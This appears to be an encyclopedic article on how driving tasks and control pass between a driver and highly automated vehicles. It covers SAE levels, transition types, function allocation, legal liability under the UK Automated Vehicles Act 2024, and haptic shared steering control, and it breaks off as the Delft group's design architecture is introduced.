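# Sharing and transferring control between a driver and a highly automated vehicle

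## Background: who drives, and how control changes hands

In a highly automated car, the automation steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches while a person sits in the driver's seat. That person can take over at any time and sometimes has to. The driver and the automation therefore need a way to divide the work and pass it back and forth while the car is moving. Research on the subject mostly concerns who is steering at any moment, how each can predict what the other is about to do, and whether enough time remains to correct a mistake.

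Most of the ways control changes hands can occur in one motorway journey. A driver steers up the slip road by hand, settles into a lane and presses a button to switch on the automation. It keeps the car in its lane and maintains the distance to the car in front. Because her car's system permits it, she reads her messages. Twenty minutes later the car approaches roadworks with temporary markings, which the automation cannot handle. A chime sounds and a symbol flashes. This is a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. She puts down her phone, takes the wheel and drives through the narrowed lanes. Beyond the roadworks she switches the automation on again. Some kilometres later a lorry in the next lane begins to drift towards her, so she grabs the wheel and steers away. This is an override, a driver input that takes precedence over the automation without a takeover request.

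### The tasks and levels of driving

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, divide driving into three primary tasks: steering, speed control and monitoring. Monitoring means watching the road closely enough to know what is going on. On the slip road the driver performs all three tasks. When she presses the button, the automation takes over steering and speed control. She stops monitoring a little later, without pressing anything, when she looks down at her phone. Lu and colleagues assume that the automation monitors all the time, because machines are good at repetitive watching, so only the driver's monitoring varies.

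A control transition is a change in who performs any of these tasks. Lu and colleagues limit the term to steering and speed control, and use "monitoring transition" when only the driver's attention changes.

Driving also has levels that differ in time scale. The Dutch psychologist John Michon set out the usual scheme in 1985. The top level is navigation, the choice of destination and route, which takes minutes or longer. Below it are manoeuvres such as overtaking, which take seconds, and at the bottom is moment-to-moment control, the small corrections of wheel and pedal that a driver makes without thinking. The draft United Nations rules on automated driving give the system the "tactical and operational" functions, which are the two lower levels, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*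 (2026), by the software company AUTOCRYPT, explains that choosing a destination and planning a route are outside the driving task that the rules define. So even a driver who has handed over all three primary tasks still decides where the car is going. If she decides to leave at the next exit but does not enter this in the navigation system, the automation has no information about her plan until she moves the wheel.

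### Level 2, Level 3 and the word "highly"

The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering association, sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0 to 5. SAE first published it in 2014, according to auto motor und sport's *Lenk-Assistenzsysteme im Test*. The levels depend mainly on how the driver and the automation divide the three tasks, and on which of the two must step in when the automation reaches its limits.

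Level 1 automates either steering or speed control. Level 2 automates both, but the driver must supervise all the time and be able to take over at once. At Level 3, according to the news agency dpa in WNOZ's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht*, drivers may turn away from the traffic in certain situations but must take over when the automation prompts them to, with sufficient warning. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited area of operation. The driver on the motorway may read her messages only because her car has a Level 3 system. In a Level 2 car she would have to watch the road throughout, even if it followed exactly the same path at the same speed.

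A vehicle's level of automation depends on which driving task the system performs, under what conditions, and who bears the responsibility, not on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, according to Maja Ouertani of the Swiss Federal Roads Office in Blick's *Autonomes Fahren in der Schweiz*. She adds that carmakers' labels such as "Level 2+" do not change this. The driver of a hands-free Level 2 car is still fully responsible for it.

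"Highly automated" is used loosely for any car that can drive itself for long stretches with a driver on board, which includes the better Level 2 systems as well as Level 3. German usage was once narrower. In 2010 the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) drew up five categories, which MDR's *Automatisierten Fahren in Deutschland in Grenzen erlaubt* lists. In the category *hochautomatisiert*, the car does all the driving, mainly on motorways, and the driver may attend to other things but gets several seconds' warning before she has to take the wheel. This is essentially SAE Level 3. MDR calls it "Level 4" because it numbers the BASt categories from 1, while SAE uses "high automation" for its own Level 4, where nobody needs to respond to a request to take over. An older German text on highly automated driving is therefore usually about a car whose driver must take over when asked.

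### Trading control and sharing it

The SAE levels treat steering and speed control as tasks that each belong to either the driver or the automation. This is traded control, in which only one party controls a given task at any moment. Most of the motorway journey fits this description, but when the driver seized the wheel, she and the automation were briefly both acting on the steering.

Some systems use shared control, in which the driver and the automation act on the same task at the same time. Lu and colleagues mention accelerator pedals that press back against the foot to help the driver keep a distance or save fuel, and steering wheels that apply a force to guide the driver back into the lane or away from a car in the blind spot. They also point out that the levels of automation defined by BASt, SAE and the American road safety agency NHTSA do not cover such systems, because all three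 schemes assign each function to either the driver or the automation.

The argument for sharing control is that a driver who always does part of the steering is less likely to lose track of the situation. In 2016, Lu and colleagues called the results so far promising for shared control as an optional mode, especially where the automation drives imperfectly. However, a driver and automation that share a steering wheel can try to turn it in opposite directions, a problem that trading control largely avoids.

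### Driving states and four types of transition

SAE levels classify what a system is built to do, and are too coarse to describe what happens from one minute to the next. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, proposed a finer description, which Lu and colleagues revised a year later. Each task has a pair of switches and a pair of weights. For steering, their diagram amounts to this sum:

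steering command = (Sₐ × Kₐ × automation's signal) + (S_d × K_d × driver's signal)

Each S is a switch, 1 when on and 0 when off, and each K is a weight. Speed control has a sum of the same form. Under traded control, exactly one switch of each pair is on and its weight is 1. Under shared control, both switches are on for at least one task, and the weights determine how much each party contributes. Lu and colleagues chose simple multipliers for readability and acknowledge that a real control system can be more complex. Alpha represents the driver's monitoring, from 0 for a driver asleep at the wheel to 1 for a driver fully aware of the situation.

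Six static driving states follow from the traded settings:

- State 1: the driver steers, controls the speed and monitors. This is manual driving.
- State 2.1: the automation controls the speed and the driver steers, as with adaptive cruise control.
- State 2.2: the automation steers and the driver controls the speed.
- State 3: the automation does both, and the driver monitors permanently.
- State 4: the automation does both, and the driver monitors some of the time.
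- State 5: the automation does both, and the driver does not monitor at all.

Lu and de Winter defined alpha as the amount of monitoring the driver has to do, so their states closely followed the official levels. Lu and colleagues instead defined it as the amount the driver actually does. A driver who keeps glancing at a phone in a Level 2 car is in State 3 under the earlier definition and State 4 under the later one. The later definition is the better guide to danger because it distinguishes attentive from inattentive drivers in the same model of car. It is also harder to apply, because a car cannot measure a driver's awareness directly and has to infer it from signs such as gaze direction.

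Lu and de Winter classify transitions between states by who initiates the change and who is in control after it, which gives four types. Their abbreviations for these types appear throughout the research literature.

| Type | Who initiates | Who is in control afterwards | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAC | Driver | Automation | The driver switches on adaptive cruise control on a quiet motorway |
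| DIDC | Driver | Driver | The driver sees a lorry drifting towards the car and takes the wheel |
| AIDC | Automation | Driver | The automation issues a takeover request before roadworks |
| AIAC | Automation | Automation | The driver fails to react to a stopped car ahead, and automatic emergency braking intervenes |

A party that initiates a change and takes control itself, as in DIDC and AIAC, has usually prepared for it. In the other two types, the change can catch the receiving party unprepared. Lu and colleagues consider AIDC essential to safety for this reason, and researchers have studied it more than the other types. Driver-initiated changes can also be unsafe. Lu and colleagues list cases where a driver takes the wheel after minutes of inattention, or while following another car so closely that the automation would have done better.

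They also separate optional transitions from mandatory ones, which turns four types into six. A driver may switch the automation off because she enjoys driving (optional) or because she has noticed that it is failing (mandatory). The automation only follows rules in its software, so the transitions it initiates are always mandatory. Some traffic jam assistants, for example, switch themselves off after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. A suggestion from the automation does not count as initiating a transition, because the driver still decides.

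The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Lu and de Winter classified a car's entry into a platoon, a closely spaced column of automated vehicles, as AIAC; a year later, Lu and colleagues gave the same event as an example of DIAC. Lu and de Winter also don't count a temporary interruption as a transition if it leaves the state unchanged, such as when a driver adjusts the set speed without switching off the cruise control. By that reasoning, the lorry episode is a transition if the automation switches off when the driver seizes the wheel, but arguably not if it stays on, yields to her and continues when she lets go.

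A more serious limit is that Lu and colleagues classify only successful transitions, in retrospect. Their six states don't cover a driver who believes the automation is steering when it has switched itself off. They mention that neither party may be in control of a task, but leave this situation unclassified because nobody is then performing the task. These omitted cases matter most for the question of whether driver and automation understand each other.

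### Where the ideas came from

Concern about handing control back to a human predates automated cars. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that industrial automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when needed. People are poor at monitoring for long periods, and they have to take over when the situation is most difficult. Lu and colleagues cite later evidence that supports her, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on people working with automation. It found that side effects, such as poor performance when the automation fails, grow with the degree of automation.

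Experiments on cars came in two waves. In the late 1990s, researchers studied how drivers might enter and leave special lanes for automated vehicles, which nobody had yet built. From about 2010, they used systems similar to those on sale to measure drivers' reaction times, attention and workload.

The idea that driver and automation might work together, rather than replace each other, has separate origins. The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc studied cooperation between people and machines in settings such as air traffic control. In his account, two parties cooperate when each one's actions or goals can affect the other's task and each tries to manage those effects to make the other's work easier. This requires each to know something about what the other is trying to do.

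Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA proposed the rider and horse as a model for vehicle automation in 2003. A horse can keep to a path and avoid a tree while its rider looks at the view. The rider feels through the reins and saddle what the horse is about to do, and the horse feels the rider. On a tight rein the rider directs nearly every step, on a loose one the horse mostly guides itself, and any degree of control in between is possible. In a car, the steering wheel and pedals would replace the reins. This model suits shared control much better than the on-off button does, but it makes the automation seem safer than it is in one respect. A horse avoids a ditch to protect itself, whereas an automated car will steer smoothly towards an obstacle that its sensors have missed.

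### Late 2026: Level 3 retreats and hands-free driving spreads

Cars like the one in the motorway example have become harder to buy in Germany. Mercedes-Benz offered Level 3 in the S-Class and the EQS but has dropped it from the revised S-Class, WNOZ reports, and BMW dropped it when it updated the 7 Series. Stellantis had already shelved its programme in 2025. In April 2026, analysts at S&P Global attributed the retreat to high cost, weak demand and slow regulation. The equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000, and until recently it worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet sufficient to make Level 3 profitable. These explanations come largely from the companies themselves, and S&P Global gives no sales figures with them. They concern the business case, however, and S&P Global thinks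 the systems themselves worked.

Hands-free Level 2 is replacing Level 3. Mercedes plans to introduce it in Germany and the United States from the end of 2026, at up to 130 km/h on German motorways and with lane changes that the car starts itself. WNOZ lists similar hands-free functions at BMW and Audi, while Volkswagen's Travel Assist still requires the driver to touch the wheel. S&P Global expects such systems to spread much faster than Level 3 up to 2030, partly because liability stays with the driver. The shift makes the division of tasks awkward, because the car does nearly everything a Level 3 car did but the driver must keep watching the road.

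China is moving towards Level 3. The first manufacturers there have obtained licences, according to WNOZ, and Volkswagen recently received a permit to test Level 3 on public roads, though many cars still drive at Level 2. Hands-free driving remains forbidden in mainland China at both levels, S&P Global notes. The Bulgarian daily 24 часа reports in *КМГ* that stricter safety standards for developing Level 3 and Level 4 systems will apply from July 2027, and that the industry ministry is drafting mandatory national standards that build on new United Nations rules.

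The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, voted for those rules on 24 June 2026. They cover Levels 3 to 5 but not assistance systems. The forum voted twice because the rules fall under two treaties with different members (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the European Union and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same technical content but belongs to a 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States, Canada and China. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) points out that Regulation 26 does not bind a country until that country writes it into national law.

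Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month", while an official of the forum told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The two estimates probably refer to different instruments. Sandhu and colleagues say a global technical regulation normally takes effect about a month after formal notification. The treaty procedure for Regulation 185 is slower, and the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft in its formal notice of 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, which would be about 30 January 2027.

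Level 3 cars in Europe depend on the older UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use such a system on the road only in countries that have adopted the regulation into national law. According to S&P Global, only a few have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

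## Deciding who does which part of the driving

Before a car can hand over control, its designers have to decide which tasks the driver performs, which the automation performs, and what makes that division change. Engineers call this function allocation or task allocation. The SAE levels describe the resulting division for a whole system, but not how to choose it.

### Fixed and dynamic allocation

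The classic method compares people and machines task by task. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues, who were working on air traffic control, listed what people did better than the machines of the time, such as recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines did better, such as responding quickly and precisely and doing repetitive work. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes two cruder methods. Designers can automate everything they know how to automate and leave the rest to the person, or automate only where a machine costs less than a person. All three methods produce a fixed allocation, in which each task stays with the party first given it.

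Under Fitts's list, the automation would keep the car in its lane on a motorway and the driver would handle unusual situations. That is a reasonable start, but a driver who has better judgement than the automation in the morning may be too tired to use it four hours later. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, add that designers have traditionally allocated functions in static settings such as factory floors, where the user can start and stop a task and a late transfer does no harm. On a motorway, a late transfer can be dangerous because a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second.

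Inagaki uses the airliner to show why a fixed division of tasks between pilot and automation fails. Pilots usually control both the lateral and the vertical path during take-off, leave the vertical path to the automation in the climb, hand over both in cruise and take one back for landing. If each task had to stay with either the pilot or the automation for the whole flight, only four designs would be possible, and none would be practical. Dynamic allocation lets the division change while the system is running.

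He reserves the word "adaptive" for dynamic allocation that follows criteria, such as the operator's workload or the safety of the system. A driver who switches the automation off because she enjoys driving has changed the allocation, but no such criterion was involved. An adaptive system needs a rule of the form "if this happens, move this task to that party", and Inagaki sorts the possible triggers into three groups:

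- **Events.** The allocation changes when something defined in advance occurs, such as the end of the mapped road. This is the easiest kind to build, but it takes little account of how the particular driver is coping.
- **Measurements.** Sensors estimate the driver's state from signs such as pupil size or heart rate. This suits individual differences, but the measurement comes after the moment when help may already have been necessary, and some people dislike constant monitoring.
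- **Models.** The automation predicts the driver's workload or intentions from a model of human performance. In principle it can act early, if the model is good enough.

Changing the allocation can itself impair performance. Inagaki cites an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, who switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. A rule that reallocates control after every small change in the driver or the road could therefore do more harm than a fixed division.

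### The ABV procedure

The French research project ABV, which began in October 2009 and ran for 42 months, worked out rules for dividing the driving between the driver and the automation in slow traffic. Sentouh, Popieul and colleagues describe four modes in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicle*. In MANUAL the driver does everything. In ASIC the automation controls the speed and the driver steers. In SCOUT the automation does both, but only below 50 km/h and on a "secured" route, for which it has a detailed map and the locations of the emergency lanes. The fourth mode is an automatic emergency stop.

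A diagram of states and conditions governs every change between them. For a driver who wants to use SCOUT it works roughly as follows:

1. She presses the SCOUT button. The mode starts only if the system reports no fault and the secured route ahead is longer than a threshold, D0.
2. During the drive, the automation keeps checking the remaining route and a camera-based monitor checks whether she is drowsy or distracted. When the remaining distance falls below a second threshold, D1, it signals that the route is ending.
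3. Below D2, or earlier if she seems drowsy, a wake-up procedure begins. As long as more than D2 remains, she can end it by becoming alert again or pressing an acknowledgement button.
4. If SCOUT develops a fault while speed control still works, the automation gives back the steering and keeps the speed. It does this only if the monitor finds her neither drowsy nor distracted. If speed control has failed as well, she gets both tasks back, on the same condition.
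5. If the wake-up procedure runs out of time, or the distance falls below D3, the car stops by itself. It uses the emergency lane if it can find a path there and otherwise stops in the traffic lane.

She can also leave SCOUT at any time by pressing a button, braking, or using the accelerator or steering wheel forcefully enough.

The procedure combines events (the end of the route) with measurements (drowsiness). The monitor attaches a validity signal to each reading. A reading of drowsiness triggers the wake-up procedure only if it is valid, so a faulty camera does not keep raising alarms. A handover after a fault requires readings that are both good and valid, so a faulty camera blocks the handover. The acknowledgement button is a weaker point, since pressing it proves only that the driver is awake enough to do so.

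All of this is a specification. Sentouh and colleagues report simulator results on steering conflicts within SCOUT and call for tests with more people. The results don't show whether drivers understood the mode changes or whether the thresholds left enough time.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In the ABV diagram, every move to more automation in ordinary driving needs a button press by the driver. The automation can only return tasks or stop the car. "Who is in charge?" is therefore too vague a question, because the party that is steering may not be the one with the right to change the arrangement. Frank Flemisch, who helped to propose the rider-and-horse model, and his colleagues separate four things:

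- **Ability** is having the means to perceive, decide and act, including enough time.
- **Authority** is what a party may do. It covers both the right to perform a task and the right to change who performs it.
- **Control** is actually influencing what the car does.
- **Responsibility** is being answerable for the result. On the machine's side it falls to the people and companies behind it.

Ability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent with one another, so nobody should be responsible for something they have no authority over, or have authority over something they are unable to do. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, later connected these four concepts to autonomy and accountability.

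A driver asleep in a Level 2 car badly breaks this rule. The automation has control, and she has no ability to drive until she wakes. Yet she keeps full authority, so an arm slumping onto the wheel could count as a steering command. She also has all the responsibility, because Level 2 requires her to supervise throughout. The arrangement can look safe for many kilometres, because the automation's ability is sufficient until it meets something it cannot handle.

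A driver who has just been woken may still be impaired. Merat and Louw ask whether a properly working system should hand control to an impaired driver who asks for it, since she has the authority to start the transition but may lack the ability to drive after it. They think it sensible to give drivers less authority after long periods of automated driving. But the automation would then have to assess the driver's condition, and if it wrongly found her unfit, it would shut out a capable driver, perhaps one who had noticed that the automation was failing.

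Automatic emergency braking raises a different problem. Suppose the car in front brakes hard while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. If she is distracted, only the automation is able to prevent a crash. If she has seen a gap and is pulling out to overtake, she may be better able to avoid one than the automation. The pedal signal can be the same in both cases. When the driver and the automation both try to control the speed, the designer has already decided whose input prevails, but the driver will probably be held responsible for the outcome. The European research project HAVEit let the driver take control back even during an automatic emergency manoeuvre. This broke the consistency rule, because she might be unable to cope, but the designers accepted that to comply with the liability rules of the time.

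Responsibility can also pass to the driver without her knowledge. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without alerting the driver. Drivers left their lane more often and took longer to regain control when they had been doing a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever than when they had only been watching the road.

### The argument for automation that acts unasked

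Automatic emergency braking takes control without a request from the driver. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued for two decades that this is sometimes right, against a tradition in which the human always decides. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give the argument its most exact form. Its steps are these:

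1. Drivers sometimes fail to do what a situation requires, such as braking, or do something it rules out, such as moving into the path of a faster car.
2. Automation can often detect both the danger and what the driver is or isn't doing about it.
3. It can then warn her or act by itself. A warning leaves the decision with her, but she needs time to understand it and may ignore it.
4. Acting therefore prevents at least as many accidents as warning, given the same sensors.
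5. So when safety matters most and time is short, the automation should have the authority to act.

The fourth step rests on a small piece of probability. Let *d* be the chance that the automation recognises a real danger, *n* the chance that it correctly notices that the driver is not braking, and *r* the chance that she brakes in time after a warning. If the two kinds of detection fail independently, the chances of avoiding an accident are:

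with a warning: d × n × r

with automatic braking: d × n

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, automatic braking is never worse than a warning. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning would prevent 75% of accidents and automatic braking 94%.

Sensor errors can also make the automation mistake a safe situation for a dangerous one. If *f* is the probability of this mistake, a driver who is rightly not braking gets a false intervention with probability f × n, whether the car warns the driver or brakes automatically. A false warning is annoying, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision. The automation can reduce *f* by waiting for more information, but this leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Automatic braking needs less time, so this again favours action over warnings.

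The formulas do not account for how rare danger is. Suppose that one traffic situation in 100,000 is dangerous and that the automation misjudges one safe situation in 10,000. It would then brake wrongly about ten times for every time it braked correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each false braking does. The argument therefore shows that acting is better *in a real emergency*, but not that a given system should have the authority to act, which requires *f* to be very small.

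Inagaki uses an aviation example to show how the authority to decide might depend on timing. If an engine fails during take-off, the crew has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop or continue. His mathematical model gives the decision to the pilot well below the critical speed, and to the computer very close to it if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances. In experiments, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority in this way did.

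### Who should have the final say

The main opposition comes from human-centred automation, a school of design that grew up around aviation. It holds that the human must keep final authority, partly because computers fail. If the automation can take control on its own, the driver has to watch it for mistakes as well as watching the road. Inagaki accepts this drawback but argues, following the engineer William Rouse, that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. A driver with enough time to notice the stopped car and authorise the automation to brake could have braked without it.

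Laboratory evidence is divided on whether the person or the computer should initiate a change of control. In experiments that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to use the automation. Other experiments found that letting the computer decide worked better when workload could change abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they should. These were multitask laboratory studies from the early 1990s, so they are limited evidence about the right rule for a car, but they count against always letting the same party decide.

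A second objection is automation surprise, people's astonishment when a system does something they did not expect and cannot explain. Adaptive systems are especially prone to it because the driver may believe that one condition holds while the automation has detected a slightly different one and applies a different rule. Inagaki gives the example of a third vehicle cutting in while adaptive cruise control is on. If the driver assumes that the automation has started following the new car, she may wait for it to brake while it is still following the original car. His remedy is a display that shows which car the automation is tracking. This helps with slow changes, but in an emergency the driver has no time to read it.

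Repeated surprises reduce a driver's trust in a system, and a driver who distrusts it may stop using it. Regulators have worried more about drivers trusting a system too much. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that Japanese manufacturers designed their emergency braking to reduce the damage of a collision rather than avoid it, because authorities feared that drivers would rely on a fully capable system and stop paying attention. Inagaki doubts that they would. He argues that drivers gain something by relying on adaptive cruise control, which frees their attention for long periods, but that nobody would risk their life for the few seconds during which emergency braking acts. The reasoning is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it, and drivers might become less careful in general without ever deciding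 to rely on the brakes.

In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automation that braked when they had failed to, but were less willing to accept automation that stopped them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people tolerate help with something they have missed but resent being stopped from doing something they want to do. As a compromise, they suggest letting the automation take control without asking but allowing the driver to take it back, for example by turning a stiffened wheel harder. The experiments assumed perfect sensors, so acceptance in real cars may well be lower.

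### Who answers for the driving in law

The principle that the human decides also appears in law. Article 13.1 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint programme of government, industry and universities, took the same position. Under its guidelines, listed in Inagaki (2011), the driver is always in charge, should monitor the assistance system while it acts, and must be able to override it. The driver therefore remains responsible even when the system has control. However, the guidelines concern assistance systems and predate the sale of Level 3 cars, so they are not a guide to current Japanese law on automated driving.

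Britain has chosen to let responsibility move. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) creates a legal role called the user-in-charge. This is a person in an authorised automated vehicle who is in position to control it but is not doing so, while an authorised automated driving feature is engaged. Section 7, *Transition demands* (2024), defines a transition demand as the vehicle's demand that this person assume control by the end of a set time, the transition period. On a journey that reaches roadworks, criminal liability for the way the car is driven would change like this:

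| Moment | The driver's position |
|---|---|
| The automation is driving and has made no demand | Immune, as user-in-charge |
| The transition period is running | Still immune |
| The period has ended and she has not taken over | No longer immune, with one exception for certain failures by the vehicle |
| She has taken over | Liable for her own driving |

The last row has a qualification. If the automation steers badly just before she takes the wheel and this leads to an offence afterwards, she remains protected unless her own driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. To claim the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, so records of when the demand began and ended could decide a case. If she relies on the exception for failures by the vehicle, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the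 prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The user-in-charge has immunity only for the manner of driving. For other purposes the law treats her as the driver, so she can still commit offences connected with her condition or qualifications, and she has to pay tolls. She also loses this immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that the automation runs where it is not authorised.

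The Act treats a sleeping driver differently here than at Level 2. The definition of a user-in-charge does not mention being awake. It requires her to be "in position" to exercise control, and section 49 refers to someone who *moves* out of that position, which suggests that "position" means where she sits. If so, she could be immune while she sleeps and the automation drives, then lose that immunity by sleeping through a transition demand. The Act would then return responsibility to someone no more able to drive than before. Section 49 softens this a little by not treating everything the vehicle does as her doing.

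Some responsibility also falls on the company behind the vehicle, the "authorised self-driving entity". It must be of good repute and financial standing, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and will be listed in a public register for each authorised vehicle. The government has consulted on the entity's continuing duties and the user-in-charge's legal responsibilities, according to Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road*. The consultation closed in March 2026, and the government had not published its response by late July.

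Little of this applies yet. The sections on the user-in-charge need regulations to bring them into force. Sections 55 and 56, which extend older offences on tampering and unsuitable parts to software, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Most of Part 5, on permits for automated passenger services, followed on 15 May (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect. In July 2026 that statement was still a draft, open for consultation until 9 September. Without an authorised vehicle there could be no user-in-charge, so no driver in Britain could then claim the new immunity.

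## The steering wheel and pedals as a shared interface

When the driver and the automation steer at the same time, both usually act on the same steering wheel. The driver turns it by hand, and an electric motor applies its own turning force. Both also get information through the wheel, since the driver can feel what the motor is doing and the automation can measure how the wheel moves while the motor pushes it.

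*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines haptic, or touch-based, shared control by two conditions. The driver and the automation can both exert forces on a control, and the position of that control remains the direct input to the vehicle. The second condition helps the driver follow what is going on, because the position of the steering wheel is always the command the car carries out, whether the driver, the automation or both turned it.

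### The forces on the wheel

A steering wheel obeys Newton's law for rotating objects. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, use a model that comes down to this:

wheel inertia × angular acceleration = driver torque + automation torque + road and friction torque

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (Nm). On a wheel with a radius of 20 cm, 2 Nm corresponds to a pull of 10 newtons at the rim, about the weight of a litre of water.

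Inertia is the resistance of the steering wheel, the linkage and the front wheels to changes in their rotation. Angular acceleration is how quickly that rotation changes. The driver's hands supply the driver torque, and the motor supplies the automation torque. The road torque comes from the tyres, which pull the front wheels back towards straight ahead. Drivers notice it when they loosen their grip after a corner and the steering wheel turns back towards centre. Griffiths and Gillespie model the road torque as proportional to the steering angle, which is enough for a simulator running at constant speed, but in a real car it also depends on the car's speed. Friction opposes the steering wheel's movement and, in their model, increases with the speed of that movement.

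In a long bend the wheel stays still, so the torques on it must cancel out. If the tyres pull the wheel back with 3 Nm and the motor pushes it into the bend with 2 Nm, the driver supplies and feels only 1 Nm. But if she knows from experience that such a bend takes 3 Nm, she can infer that the motor is supplying the other 2 Nm. She can do this without thinking in numbers. Griffiths and Gillespie expect the guidance to feel familiar, like front tyres running along a rut in the road.

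A driver's ability to tell from the steering wheel whether the motor is helping depends on her sense of how the car should feel. On ice, the tyres pull back less and the wheel becomes lighter, so she could mistake a slippery road for help from the motor.

Just as the driver can feel what the automation is doing, the automation can estimate the driver's torque. It would use the movement of the wheel, a model of the road torque, and its own torque, for which it has an exact figure because it commands the motor. The controller that Griffiths and Gillespie built used only the wheel angle, the car's position and heading, and a map of the road. It had no information about the driver's reasons for steering, so it resisted a driver who was steering round an obstacle exactly as it resisted one who was drifting off course.

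### The automation as a virtual spring

The motor in that simulator followed a very simple rule:

automation torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle)

The target angle is the steering wheel angle that the automation calculates for the road ahead, and it changes as the road bends. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel toward this angle. With a stiffness of 0.25 Nm per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 8 degrees away from the target feels a pull of 2 Nm. Doubling the stiffness would increase the pull at that angle to 4 Nm.

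These figures are only an illustration. The spring that Griffiths and Gillespie describe in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* was far softer. Its stiffness was 1.2 Nm per radian, or about 0.02 Nm per degree, so a driver 8 degrees from the target would have felt less than 0.2 Nm. They also capped the motor's torque at 0.82 Nm, which the spring reached at about 39 degrees, so the driver could always overpower it.

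Their automation set the target angle by finding the nearest point on the centreline and aiming the front wheels at a point 10 metres further along the road. They took the idea from a model of how people steer, hoping that the motor would mostly push the way the driver was already turning.

Abbink and colleagues call the spring's stiffness the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness, the driver steers alone. If the spring is too stiff for her to move the wheel away from the target, the automation steers alone. Any setting in between is possible. The rider-and-horse model fits on this scale. In a flight simulator Abbink and colleagues describe, the "loose rein" mode gave the automation a stiff spring, and the "tight rein" mode gave it a softer one, so that the pilot did most of the steering.

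The driver's arms have a stiffness too. She can relax and let the wheel move, give way in the direction of the push, or tense opposing muscles at the same time and hold the wheel firmly. If her arms also act like a spring, and the road torque is small enough to ignore, the wheel settles at a weighted average of the two angles:

wheel angle = (K_d × driver's angle + Kₐ × automation's angle) ÷ (K_d + Kₐ)

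Here K_d is the stiffness of her arms and Kₐ that of the virtual spring. Suppose she aims for a wheel angle of 12 degrees and the automation for 4, with stiffnesses of 0.75 and 0.25 Nm per degree. The wheel settles at 10 degrees, where each side pulls against the other with 1.5 Nm. If she relaxes her arms to 0.25 Nm per degree, it moves to 8 degrees. The formula resembles the weighted sum that Lu and de Winter use to describe driving states, except that the designer sets only the automation's weight, Kₐ, while the driver sets K_d with her muscles and can change it at any moment without pressing a button.

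A stiff spring keeps the car on course through gusts of wind and on a sloping road surface, but the driver has to work hard to steer anywhere else. A soft spring is easy to overpower but gives little help. Abbink and colleagues found that experimenters who used a fixed stiffness never explained how they chose it, and most seem to have used trial and error.

### Four design choices

Stiffening the spring makes the motor do more of the steering in bends, but it also makes the wheel harder to turn away from the target. With a single spring, the designer cannot adjust these two effects separately.

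Earlier guidance at Delft University of Technology had a similar fault. It predicted where the car would be in 0.7 seconds if the steering did not change, compared this position with the middle of the lane, and turned the difference into torque. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, call this the "meshed" controller because a designer cannot change the path without also changing the force. When Van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2015), in *Haptic Guidance, Interaction Between the Guidance Model and Tuning*, varied the guidance rule to suit individual drivers, the automation's authority also appeared to change.

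*Four design choices for haptic shared control* (van Paassen, Boink and colleagues, 2017) describes the Delft group's answer, an architecture with four separate settings.

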